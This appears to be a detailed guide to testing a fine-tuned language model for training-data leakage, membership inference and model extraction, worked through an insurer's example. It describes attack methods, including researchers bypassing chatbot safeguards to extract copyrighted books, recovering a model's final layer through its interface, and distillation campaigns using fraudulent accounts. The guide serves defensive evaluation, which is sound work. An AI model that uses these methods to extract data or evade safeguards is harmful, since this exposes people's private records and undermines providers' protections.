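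Longer suffixes produce fewer hits but better evidence. When the researchers used probabilities instead of greedy decoding and set the false positive rate to about 0.1%, the excess over that rate was 2.64% for 50-token suffixes and 1.06% for 10-token suffixes.

The guarantee applies to one passage at a time, so a run over all 200,000 letters could flag about 200 by chance. A score below the threshold doesn't show that a letter is safe, because another prompt might make the model reproduce it.

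The guarantee also depends on the controls. In a comparison of whole books, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues matched *The Hunger Games* with a later novel in the series, but that novel repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had seen. Such passages raise the threshold and make the test more cautious. The insurer's held-back letters have the same problem, since they contain standard paragraphs that also appear in training letters. This mostly helps the insurer, because the comparison removes those paragraphs and leaves the text specific to a claimant.

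A passage can pass the test even if an attacker could not realistically extract it. For Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found evidence of memorisation for 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker with 100,000 queries per passage could expect to recover only 12.3% of the book word for word. The thresholds in the book comparison went as high as 10^−21. At that probability, an attacker sending 1,000 queries a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe for a 95% chance of success. The researchers therefore use the term "extractable memorization" only for passages that pass the matched comparison and could be recovered with a realistic number of queries.

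That second condition depends on the attack as well as the model. The lower-compute search by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues can find some passages that random sampling would almost never produce. It needs the model's probabilities, which anyone with the weights can compute but the insurer's text-only service would not return.

### The insurer's first result

The testers draw one random 100-token passage from each of 10,000 training letters and from each of the 10,000 controls. They use greedy decoding and count exact matches. The model reproduces 60 of the training passages and 10 of the control passages.

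The raw rate is 0.6% and the control rate is 0.1%, so the excess is 0.5 percentage points. Applied to all 200,000 training letters, at one sequence per letter, that is about 1,000 letters. The 95% confidence interval is about 670 to 1,330 if the letters are treated as independent, but letters from the same file resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

The figure of 1,000 also depends on testing only one sequence per letter. A two-kilobyte letter has roughly 450 tokens, enough for eight separate 50-token suffixes. If the memorised passages are concentrated in a few letters, testing all eight would still give about 1,000 letters. If they are spread evenly, with at most one in each letter, the number could be close to 8,000. Testers can find out which is closer by testing every passage in a smaller sample of letters.

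The subtraction gives the number of memorised matches but doesn't identify which of the 60 they are. The testers have to read the matches to find out what leaked, because fifty memorised tokens could disclose someone's spinal surgery or only repeat harmless text about the complaints procedure.

### Tests that developers have published

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a prefix test of this kind on a family of models with downloadable weights. The developers sampled a large amount of training data evenly across its sources and used 50-token prefixes and suffixes. Gemma 3 reproduced much less than earlier Gemma and Gemini models did. The versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights differed only slightly, and the version with 1 billion reproduced less. Approximate matches were about 24 times as common as exact ones on average, so counting only exact matches would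 have found roughly one in 25 matches.

The developers also ran the memorised outputs through an automatic detector of personal information and found none. This is fairly good evidence about those outputs, because the detector tends to flag too much. It is weaker evidence about personal data in general, since they ran the detector only on outputs that had matched a 50-token suffix.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on a family of commercial models, uses over 700,000 training documents and the same 50-token design. The results were similar, with lower memorisation rates than for older models and no personal information in the memorised outputs. Google also tried the divergence attack with 3,750 prompts. The models stopped producing conversational responses about 59% of the time, and about 0.2% of those outputs (four or five) matched training data, often standard code or web text. The report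 describes approximate memorisation as less severe than exact memorisation. This is reasonable for copyright, but doubtful for a medical letter with five words changed.

Neither report describes a comparison with unseen text. Judging by the OLMo 2 result, the lack of one probably makes little difference for web text at 50 tokens. It would matter more for the insurer, whose letters are so alike that 10 of its 60 matches have a counterpart among the controls.

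The cleanest result comes from a model trained with differential privacy. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-weight model trained from scratch with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10. Its developers tested about a million training samples and detected no exact or approximate memorisation, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had detectable memorisation.

Privacy cost a good deal of performance, as a comparison with the similarly sized Gemma 3 1B shows.

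| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easier school science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.24 | 39.75 |

Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap may come from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 training data and design. The loss is largest on factual questions, as one would expect from a method that limits the influence of any single text.

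VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, but a document could appear in the training data up to seven times. Each copy counts as a separate sequence, so seven copies weaken the bound on the change in probability from a factor of about 7 to over a million. The insurer could fine-tune with differential privacy to protect its own files, but this would not protect data that the base model had already memorised.

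Published tests lag behind model releases. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering the training data to remove certain personal information and reduce recitation, but gives no memorisation rate. An organisation that fine-tunes Gemma 4 can't assume the Gemma 3 results apply to it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* notes that memorisation varies a lot between models, between versions in the same family and between individual works.

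### Whole books from chatbots

A prefix test works best on a model that only continues text. Chatbots are trained to answer, so a prefix alone often produces a reply about the passage rather than the rest of it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could still recover long texts from four commercial chatbots. They warned the providers before publishing.

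The researchers chose thirteen books, most of which Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised heavily. They gave each chatbot the opening of a book and, if it continued the text roughly correctly, kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, but the researchers first had to bypass the safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. They counted only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words, well above the usual minimum.

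The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were the most striking.

| Chatbot | Share of the book recovered | Safeguards bypassed first | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced over 94% of four books, two of them still in copyright in the United States, but most of the experiments recovered 10% of the book or less. Extraction failed at the first step with all four chatbots for one of the thirteen books, and for a control novel published in July 2025, after their training data ended. A low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok 3 came to about 3,700 words.

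Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each chatbot and mostly report the best run, so the table doesn't rank the four by risk. The study also doesn't estimate how much of a typical book a chatbot would reproduce. It shows that people can extract large amounts of memorised text from a query service despite its safeguards, sometimes for a few dollars. Courts are considering how copyright law applies to such copying.

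Repetition is the strongest known driver of memorisation. Copies and quotations of *Harry Potter* appear all over the web, while most of the insurer's claims letters occur once. The insurer should therefore expect lower rates than for the novel, although several passes over the same letters during fine-tuning would also count as repetition.

### What a model can reproduce and what it usually does

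All of these tests measure capability, or what someone can get out of a model by trying. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) argue in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* that evaluators should also measure propensity, or how much training text a model produces when nobody is trying to obtain it. They call their framework PropMe.

The researchers tested three models with fully public training data: Comma (7 billion weights), DFM Decoder (a version of Comma trained further on mostly Danish text) and OLMo 3 32B. Each model received five kinds of input, ranging from no prompt to the first 50 tokens of a training document. The researchers collected 200,000 outputs and searched the whole training data for matches. They removed any test sentence that occurred in the training data, so that ordinary prompts didn't accidentally become prefix tests.

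The following shares of outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text.

| Input | Share of outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4–0.9% |
| Unseen sentences from similar sources | 1.4–2.8% |
| Prefixes from training documents | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

Ordinary sentences led to far less copying than prefixes did. Surprisingly, the empty prompt produced 41.4% with OLMo 3. Most of that text was licences, code and other material that appears many times in the training data. Repetition doesn't explain all of the copying, because 6.6% of Comma's outputs without a prompt and 5.1% with a prefix contained passages that occur only once in the training data.

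Barmina and colleagues summarise the comparison in a score, f_p / (f_p + f_c), where f_p is the rate under ordinary inputs and f_c is the rate under the prefix attack. A score of 0.5 means both produce equal amounts, and a lower score means the attack produces more. For near-verbatim copying, ordinary sentences scored between 0.017 and 0.201, while OLMo 3 without a prompt scored 0.744. The score is relative, so a model that leaks heavily in both settings can get the same score as one that hardly leaks at all. Reports of the score should therefore include both rates.

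The experiment also showed a weakness in the standard prefix test, which checks only whether the model continues the document that supplied the prefix. Only 1.0–2.2% of outputs reproduced that document's true 50-token continuation, and most of the long matches came from other documents. If the opening of one claimant's letter led the insurer's model to write out another claimant's letter, the standard test would count it as a failed extraction. The testers should therefore search every output against all 200,000 letters. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) had already reported that other prompts recovered memorised text from GPT-Neo 6B that a prefix test had missed.

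Measuring propensity is useful because it reflects what happens to users who never meant to attack the model. It is a less reliable guide to attacks, because an attacker can choose the prompts, and low rates on one set of inputs don't imply low rates on another. Barmina and colleagues largely accept this. They tested only models without chat training, their prompts are not a sample of real use, and they describe PropMe as "a research measurement, not a compliance or audit instrument". A release may need both a propensity measurement and a test of what an attacker can extract.

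### Which measure suits which release

| Measure | Question it answers | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy prefix test | Does the model reproduce known passages at the first attempt? | Cheap comparison of model versions |
| Probability per query | How many queries would an attacker with the opening need? | Query limits for a service |
| Matched comparison | How much of the result is memorisation rather than predictable text? | Any release, especially with repetitive documents |
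| Attack through the service | What can a determined user obtain despite the filters? | Query service |
| Ordinary prompts | How often will users receive real training text by accident? | Query service |

When deciding whether to release the weights, the insurer should focus on how much training data the model can be made to give back, because the partner firms would have unlimited queries and no filters. Evidence that brokers rarely see a real letter in normal use would not change this.

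For the query service, the insurer needs both the attack results and a test of ordinary use. The testers could base realistic drafting requests on the held-back files, so that no training text enters the prompt. They would then search the replies for real claimants' details. Even a very low leak rate would matter, because all 40 firms using their full allowance would send 20,000 queries a day. At that volume, a leak in one reply out of 10,000 would show two claimants' details to the wrong broker every day.

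## Testing whether a model reveals who is in its data

A model may respond differently to a letter it was trained on, even if nobody can get it to reproduce the letter. Membership inference tests for that difference. The insurer's testers apply it to 10,000 training letters and the 10,000 matched controls, this time measuring how well the model predicts each letter instead of reading its output.

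### Scoring a letter against reference models

The basic score is the model's loss on a record, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. Loss alone is a poor guide to whether a record was in the training data, because a standard rejection letter has a low loss in any model that has learned the insurer's style, and an oddly worded letter may have a high loss even after training. The strongest tests therefore compare the model's loss on a letter with reference models' losses on the same letter. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) as the usual benchmark. The insurer would run it as follows.

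1. Train a set of reference models in the same way as the insurer's model, each on a random half of all the letters, controls included. Each letter is then in the training data of about half the reference models.
2. Measure every reference model's loss on the letter. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on it and another to the losses of those that didn't.
3. Measure the insurer's model's loss on the letter, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.
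4. Flag the letter if this ratio is above a threshold chosen for the acceptable false positive rate.

Suppose models that never saw a letter have an average loss of 2.10 on it, models that trained on it average 1.90, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the insurer's model has a loss of 1.92, the curve for models that trained on the letter is about 600 times as high at that point as the curve for models that didn't, which is strong evidence that the letter was in the training data. A rejection letter with an average loss of 1.20 in both groups gets a ratio near one, although the model predicts it far better.

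Training the reference models takes most of the compute. An offline version of LiRA uses only models trained without the record and measures how unusual the observed score would be among them. RMIA, another leading attack, compares the record with many other records and needs only a few reference models. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) describes a newer line of work that replaces the reference models with a statistical estimate of how the tested model's own weights could have varied.

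Indicators that take little compute can help decide which models need the full test. Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, ran the LiRA attack with 64 reference models on simple neural networks of various sizes. Some statistics calculated from the weights alone tracked the attack's success more closely than the gap between training and test accuracy did. The study used only one image dataset and one table of numerical data, so it is too early to rely on these statistics for language models.

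### Why the false positive rate has to be low

The insurer's test flags 50 of the 10,000 training letters, a true positive rate of 0.5%, and 10 of the 10,000 controls, a false positive rate of 0.1%. It correctly classifies 50 training letters and 9,990 controls, or 10,040 of the 20,000 letters, so its average accuracy is 50.2%. That is hardly better than tossing a coin, yet 50 of the 60 flags, or 83%, are correct.

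An attack can score well on average but identify few training records when false positives are kept rare. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a test ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack on image classifiers that used explanations of the classifiers' predictions and reached an AUC of 0.915–0.931. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified only 2.2–3.7% of the training records.

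The 83% also depends on the test's equal mix of training letters and controls. If a share p of the candidates were in the training data, the share of correct flags (the precision) is:

p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. A broker might check a million documents, 10,000 of which were in the training data. If the test flags 50 of those 10,000 and 990 of the others, only about 5% of the flags are right.

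Each flag multiplies the odds by TPR / FPR, which is 5 here. Odds of 1 to 99 become 5 to 99, while even odds become 5 to 1. A flag on a randomly chosen person therefore means little, but it could be enough to convince a broker who already had good reason to suspect a claim.

The factor of 5 is uncertain. Ten of the 10,000 controls were flagged, so the actual false positive rate could plausibly be between about 0.05% and 0.18%. That range alone would put the factor between about 3 and 10.

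### Guessing a hidden attribute

Some model inversion tests try to reconstruct a whole input, such as a face that a recognition model has learned. Others, usually called attribute inference, look for one hidden fact about a person. *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes an early example involving a model that recommended doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Attackers combined the recommended dose with other facts about a patient to infer the patient's genetic markers.

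A correct guess about a person is not necessarily a leak. *DeSIA* (2025) calls this the imputation issue, and *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) shows that accounting for it can overturn an alarming result. John Abowd of the Census Bureau reported that an attack on the published tables of the 2010 US census could correctly reconstruct 46% of the population and re-identify 17%. Measured against simply guessing the majority race or ethnicity, the attack revealed no vulnerability.

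Researchers use several baselines to separate leaks from good guesses. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) compares the attack's success with that of a simple predictor trained on separate data. *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) runs the attack on a second model with the same design and settings but different training data. Testers can also run the same attack on training records and on records that were not in the training data. The last two comparisons are more informative for the insurer because they remove what a model would have learned without the claimant's data.

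*Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) accepts a weaker standard. It argues that an attack demonstrates leakage if it beats guesses based on data that an attacker could realistically obtain, even if guesses based on perfectly matched data would have done as well. Such a result shows that the model is useful to an attacker, but the attacker may have learned something about a group rather than about anyone's record. The paper also finds that some groups are much more exposed than others. This finding is more useful for testers, who should also report results by group.

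To test a classifier, testers usually start with an arbitrary input and adjust it until the model confidently classifies it as the target person. They must then judge whether the result resembles that person, but the standard automated check is unreliable. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) examined 27 attack set-ups and found false positive rates of up to 99%, because many images passed the check without capturing the person's appearance. It proposes having a language model that can read images judge the results instead.

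An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent an input. According to *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025), testers can check whether embeddings reveal a personal attribute by collecting embeddings of people for whom they know that attribute and training a small classifier to predict it. The test might show that a model built to recognise eye colour also reveals ethnicity. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) separates this from cases where the model's output is itself the sensitive fact, so an attacker only has to read it.

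Embedding tests may expose the person in a submitted photo, who need not be in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues draw the same distinction between inputs and training data for explanations. They cite a study in which attackers who obtained explanation reports for customers of Google, Microsoft and IBM services could reconstruct the customers' private inputs. This doesn't require memorisation, so removing those customers from the training data would not prevent the attack.

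The insurer's testers could blank out the diagnosis in 5,000 training letters and 5,000 controls, and have the language model rank 20 possible diagnoses for each. Suppose its first choice is right for 46% of the training letters and 43% of the controls. The 43% reflects what the model has learned about claims in general, so only the difference of three percentage points is evidence of memorisation. The 95% confidence interval for that difference is roughly one to five points if the letters are independent.

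### How to validate a test

When a test finds nothing, the risk owner needs to know what it was able to detect. Brännvall and colleagues propose validating these tests as laboratories validate their methods, by running them on cases where the answer is known. The validation should establish each test's detection limit, bias and uncertainty.

Their example of 1,000 training records and a false positive rate of 0.1% shows how a detection limit is calculated. The insurer checked its pass level against this example. If the model leaks nothing, the test will still flag one record on average. It has an 8% chance of flagging three or more and a 1.9% chance of flagging four or more, so four flags are the fewest that differ from chance at the usual 5% significance level. To have a 95% chance of reaching four flags, the test must have at least a 0.77% chance of flagging each training record. That figure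 includes the 0.1% false positive rate, so the detection limit is about seven leaking records.

| Training records tested | Flags needed | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.67% (7 records) |
| 10,000 | 16 | 0.13% (13 records) |
| 100,000 | 118 | 0.036% (36 records) |

A larger test can detect leakage when a smaller share of records leak, but the number of leaking records must be higher. The table also assumes that the attack finds every leaking record. If it finds only one in ten, the limit for 1,000 records rises from 0.67% to 6.8%.

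The insurer's 50 flags are well above the 16 in the table. The threshold should be slightly higher than 16 because the insurer had to estimate its false positive rate from ten flagged controls, but about 20 flags would have been enough.

Bias can come from the choice of records or, less obviously, from the statistics. If the tested letters are more typical than those most at risk, measured leakage will be too low. In *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) found that drawing all the reference datasets from one fixed pool makes leakage look higher than it is. They also found that using a single threshold for all records can hide wide differences in false positive rates between records.

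A reassuring result does not rule out leakage. In the example with 1,000 records, a single flag is what we would expect by chance, but it is also consistent with nearly four leaking records.

### Planting records

Testers can check an attack's sensitivity with canaries, records they invent and plant in the training data. The insurer could write 400 fictitious claims letters before fine-tuning, choose 200 at random for training and hold back the rest. If the attack flags 120 of the planted letters and almost none of the others, it finds about 60% of leaks of that kind. The detection limit for 10,000 letters then rises from 0.13% to about 0.22%. If the attack finds hardly any canaries, its failure to find real letters is only weak evidence that the model doesn't reveal them.

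Making the canaries resemble the records at risk is harder. Random strings are easy to memorise and detect, so testing with them reveals little about the risk to ordinary letters. With copies of a standard letter, memorisation would be hard to detect. The insurer might invent claimants with rare conditions, unusual accidents and long correspondence, because real claimants like these probably face the highest risk.

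Validation can also reveal a faulty method. Brännvall and colleagues cite Anonymeter, a tool that tests synthetic datasets for privacy risks. Its developers mixed known proportions of real training records into a dataset and checked whether the measured risk rose accordingly. It generally did, but one of the three attacks failed the check on two datasets.

### The most exposed records

In one experiment that Brännvall and colleagues report, an attack identified 4% of all records at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Across repeated training runs, it identified the most exposed record 99.9% of the time. Reporting only the 4% figure would have left out a person whose membership was practically certain.

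Finding such people takes more than one training run. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, found that the set of records LiRA flags at very low false positive rates changes considerably when the model is retrained with a different random seed, but the ranking of records by likelihood ratio is more stable. The insurer should therefore average the rankings from several runs before deciding which letters need attention.

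Deleting the letters at the top of the list may not solve the problem. Brännvall and colleagues describe another experiment in which researchers removed the most exposed tenth of the records and retrained the models. Some records that had been safe became exposed, apparently because they were now the most unusual ones. The insurer would have to repeat the test after any deletion.

### What PrivacyGuard measures

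Instead of building all this themselves, testers can use Meta's open-source toolkit, which Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025) describe in *PrivacyGuard*. It includes LiRA, RMIA and membership inference attacks that need less computation. For language models, it also tests whether an attacker can fill in personal details masked in training text, and it calculates the probability that a query will extract data.

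PrivacyGuard reports AUC, accuracy and a figure called empirical epsilon. Differential privacy with parameters ε and δ limits how well anyone can tell training records from others, so an attack's success implies a minimum value for ε:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

A similar formula uses the rates for records outside the training data. The insurer's 0.5% and 0.1% give ln(5), or about 1.6, with δ near zero. This result is for one attack, and a better attack could give a higher figure. It also isn't a guarantee, since the insurer trained without differential privacy.

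In a demonstration, Melis and colleagues trained eight image classifiers on random halves of a standard dataset and used seven of them as reference models for the eighth. Full LiRA reached an AUC of 0.607, an accuracy of 57% and an empirical epsilon of 2.37. The offline version reached an AUC of 0.530 and an empirical epsilon of 1.11. RMIA, with three reference models, had an AUC of 0.567, but with its default settings the 95% interval for epsilon ran from −0.75 to 1.76. Because this interval includes zero, it doesn't establish leakage at that threshold, even though the AUC was clearly above 0.5.

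PrivacyGuard calculates these intervals by repeatedly resampling the attack results. It then takes the largest upper end across thresholds as its final epsilon. This number is a cautious warning signal but not a proven minimum, which would have to come from the lower end. Resampling also assumes that results for different canaries are independent, which is doubtful when all the canaries went into the same model. PrivacyGuard therefore offers a second method for audits with a single training run.

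### The case that these attacks seldom matter

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) argues that membership inference rarely threatens anyone in practice. In its example, Alice wants to know whether her neighbour Neil is in a model's training data. She knows a few facts about him, such as his age and job, and the attack flags a record that matches them. Someone else may share those facts, so Neil can plausibly deny that the record is his. He can't plausibly deny it if the data covers the whole population, but then Alice already knew that he was in it. She can also learn Neil's income only if all the matching records show similar incomes.

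*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) calls this the "membership paradox". It adds four conditions an attack should meet to count as a real threat, and applies them to 13 well-known attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset.

| Condition | Standard | Met by |
|---|---|---|
| The model isn't overfitted | Accuracy on training data at most 10 percentage points above accuracy on new data | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information |
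| The model is good enough to deploy | Accuracy within 5% of the best known | 12 of the 50 with enough information |
| The flags are reliable | Almost no false positives, and at least 95% of flags right if one candidate in ten was in the data | 16 of 61 |
| The attack is affordable | Low or moderate cost, which rules out attacks needing two or more extra models | 5 of the 13 attacks |

None of the attacks met all four conditions. If one candidate in ten is in the training data, meeting the reliability standard of 95% precision requires a true positive rate 171 times the false positive rate. The insurer's true positive rate is only five times its false positive rate.

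Domingo-Ferrer is similarly sceptical about reconstruction. Trying every possible record is infeasible once the record contains 64 or more bits of information. An attacker who produces a plausible record usually has no training data to check it against. Both papers conclude that differential privacy may often reduce accuracy more than the threat justifies.

Much of the table shows that earlier researchers attacked weak models, which doesn't prove that the attacks would fail on good ones. Jebreel and Sánchez tested that directly, giving the attacker 256 reference models. Standard measures against overfitting weakened LiRA significantly, and starting from a pretrained model weakened it further. When the attacker also had to set the threshold without seeing the tested model's training data, precision often fell from near perfect to much lower levels, especially if at most one candidate in ten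 was in the training data. This is the best evidence for the sceptics, although it comes from the same group and covers only image and shopping data.

### How well the argument holds up

The sceptics are persuasive about the typical record in a well-trained classifier, but much less so about outliers. Neil's deniability depends on other people resembling him, and a claimant with a rare disease and an unusual accident may resemble no one else. If Alice has the exact text of Neil's accident report, it is very unlikely to match someone else's by chance. Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge that some records may remain vulnerable even when a model isn't overfitted. Domingo-Ferrer objects that randomly generated canaries are outliers and make models look worse than they are. That is a fair criticism of using canaries to estimate average risk, but some real people are outliers too.

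Both papers' arguments are also weak where membership itself is sensitive. They accept that membership alone can reveal a diagnosis, but answer that the inference is seldom certain. An employer or a relative might still act on a strong suspicion, and the European draft guidelines on anonymisation consider likelihood rather than certainty. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) treats membership inference as a serious threat in clinical settings. For the insurer, the danger depends on the document. A broker who holds a settlement letter already knows about the claim, so confirming that the letter was in the training data adds little, but a stranger with an accident report could learn something new from such confirmation.

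The sceptics also assume that a test is meant to predict attacks. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) describes membership inference as a measure of leakage that also bounds the success of other attacks. For measuring leakage, it doesn't matter whether an outsider could train 256 reference models or what share of candidates were in the data. The insurer's testers have the training letters and can use the strongest attack available. Their result measures how much the model's behaviour depends on individual letters, and the precision formula then shows how often a particular attacker's flags would be correct. A high leakage figure can justify a closer look, but it doesn't show that brokers are likely to identify claimants.

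The insurer also can't rely on the review's tally because it covers only classifiers. Jebreel and colleagues leave language models for later work. Domingo-Ferrer cites a study in which attacks on pretrained language models did barely better than guessing, but notes that fine-tuned models are far more vulnerable, and the insurer's model is fine-tuned.

The 0.5% result meets the insurer's pass level of 1%, but the testers should still read the 50 flagged letters, repeat the attack with new random seeds, and check whether the letters that stay near the top of the ranking belong to claimants with unusual histories.

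## Testing whether a model can be copied through its interface

The insurer also has to test for model extraction. A competitor with a login to the query service could try to recover the model's parameters or copy its abilities. Recovering parameters depends on technical details of what the service returns, while copying abilities needs only ordinary answers. AI companies have reported copying of this kind on a very large scale.

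### Recovering parameters

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the first attack to recover exact parameters of commercial language models through a public interface. The attack recovered the entire final layer of ada and babbage, two small OpenAI models, for under $20.

A language model turns its input into a list g of h internal numbers, and its final layer, a matrix W, multiplies g to give a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the LLaMA models, h is between 4,096 and 8,192 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Every list of 32,000 scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same h columns of W, whatever the prompt. After h independent lists, every further list is a combination of earlier ones, so counting the independent lists gives h. For Pythia 1.4B, the count was 2,048. The lists also reveal W, apart from an unknown change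 of coordinates.

Carlini and colleagues found the hidden dimension, h, of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200, and estimated that extracting the model's whole final layer would cost under $2,000. They had OpenAI's approval, confirmed the results with the company and then deleted the data. The attack needed an interface that returned token probabilities or let users adjust the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) notes that many providers have since restricted access to token probabilities.

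The final layer is a small part of a model. With a hidden dimension h of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it has 131 million weights, under 2% of a model with 7 billion. Researchers can recover some small, simple networks in full, but Carlini and colleagues say those methods don't scale to production language models, which are far larger and contain components the methods can't handle. The large campaigns that providers have reported since then tried to copy models' abilities rather than their weights.

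The insurer faces little risk here because its base model is public and the service returns text without scores. The risk would be higher if the insurer had fine-tuned only the final layer and returned probabilities. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2021 attack on that kind of design. The testers can confirm that none of the service's options returns token scores or lets a user change them.

### The recorded campaigns

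In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training their models on answers from its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company accused | Exchanges | Main abilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
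| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from industry partners. Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

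In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses the six companies of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. It calls distillation the core of their strategy. Some of its details are inconsistent. The advisory says that DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the source models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 had also been public since early 2025, before the stated collection period ended.

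On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation aimed at protected reasoning, a model's internal record of working through a task, which OpenAI withholds from users. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, low-level activity began on 1 July and grew to 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped it, there were 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI, but Johnson notes that it gave no technical evidence for this.

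Anthropic has an interest in these accusations because it competes with the companies it names and uses the campaigns to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. Its counts of exchanges are still better evidence than claims about how much the copying helped, because a provider can see its own traffic but not another company's training.

### Why limits on single accounts can miss a campaign

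Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account. One of the insurer's partner firms could send that many in a day and a half without exceeding its allowance of 500 a day. The users in OpenAI's case averaged four prompts each over the two days. A limit applied to each account separately may not detect anything unusual in either case.

The number of exchanges per account varied widely around the overall average. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, an average of at least 3,400 per account, so some of those accounts should have been easier to spot.

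Providers therefore also look for patterns across accounts. The signs Anthropic lists are very high volume in a few subject areas, highly repetitive prompts, and a focus on whatever is most valuable for training. In DeepSeek's case, it also noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend comparing each subscription with its usage and watching for new accounts that immediately run at their maximum. They also recommend that companies share information, since a campaign spread over several providers may look small to each of them.

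The insurer has an easier job because it knows its 40 partner firms by name. A firm that handles a few thousand claims a year has no obvious reason to send 182,500 queries.

### Whether distillation is an attack

Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. *D-Skill* (2026) shows that transferring an ability can cost little. The method compares attempts by a stronger and a weaker OpenAI model at the same tasks, and writes the lessons into a document that the weaker model then reads. This is distillation only in a broad sense, since nobody retrains the weaker model. On a spreadsheet benchmark, it closed 83.4% of the gap between the two models, at a one-time cost of $3.28 for 99 training tasks.

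Copying a model through its interface counts as model extraction only when it is done without permission, so testers can't identify an attack from the technique alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that each common method for collecting a model's reasoning also has harmless uses, which makes detection hard.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that even unauthorised distillation isn't theft under US law. Copying a model's abilities doesn't copy its code, and generally no one owns the copyright in its outputs. A trade secret claim is difficult when anyone with an account can get the same answers. Breaking a provider's terms of service usually isn't hacking, although using false identities to return after a ban might be. Sokhansanj also cites Elon Musk's court testimony that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

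Sokhansanj conceded in July that the trade secret argument would be stronger if distillers could obtain full non-public reasoning, but saw no evidence that they could. OpenAI's September report describes a campaign to obtain such reasoning. Sokhansanj's objection to the trade secret argument still seems sound for ordinary answers, but it is now weaker for non-public reasoning.

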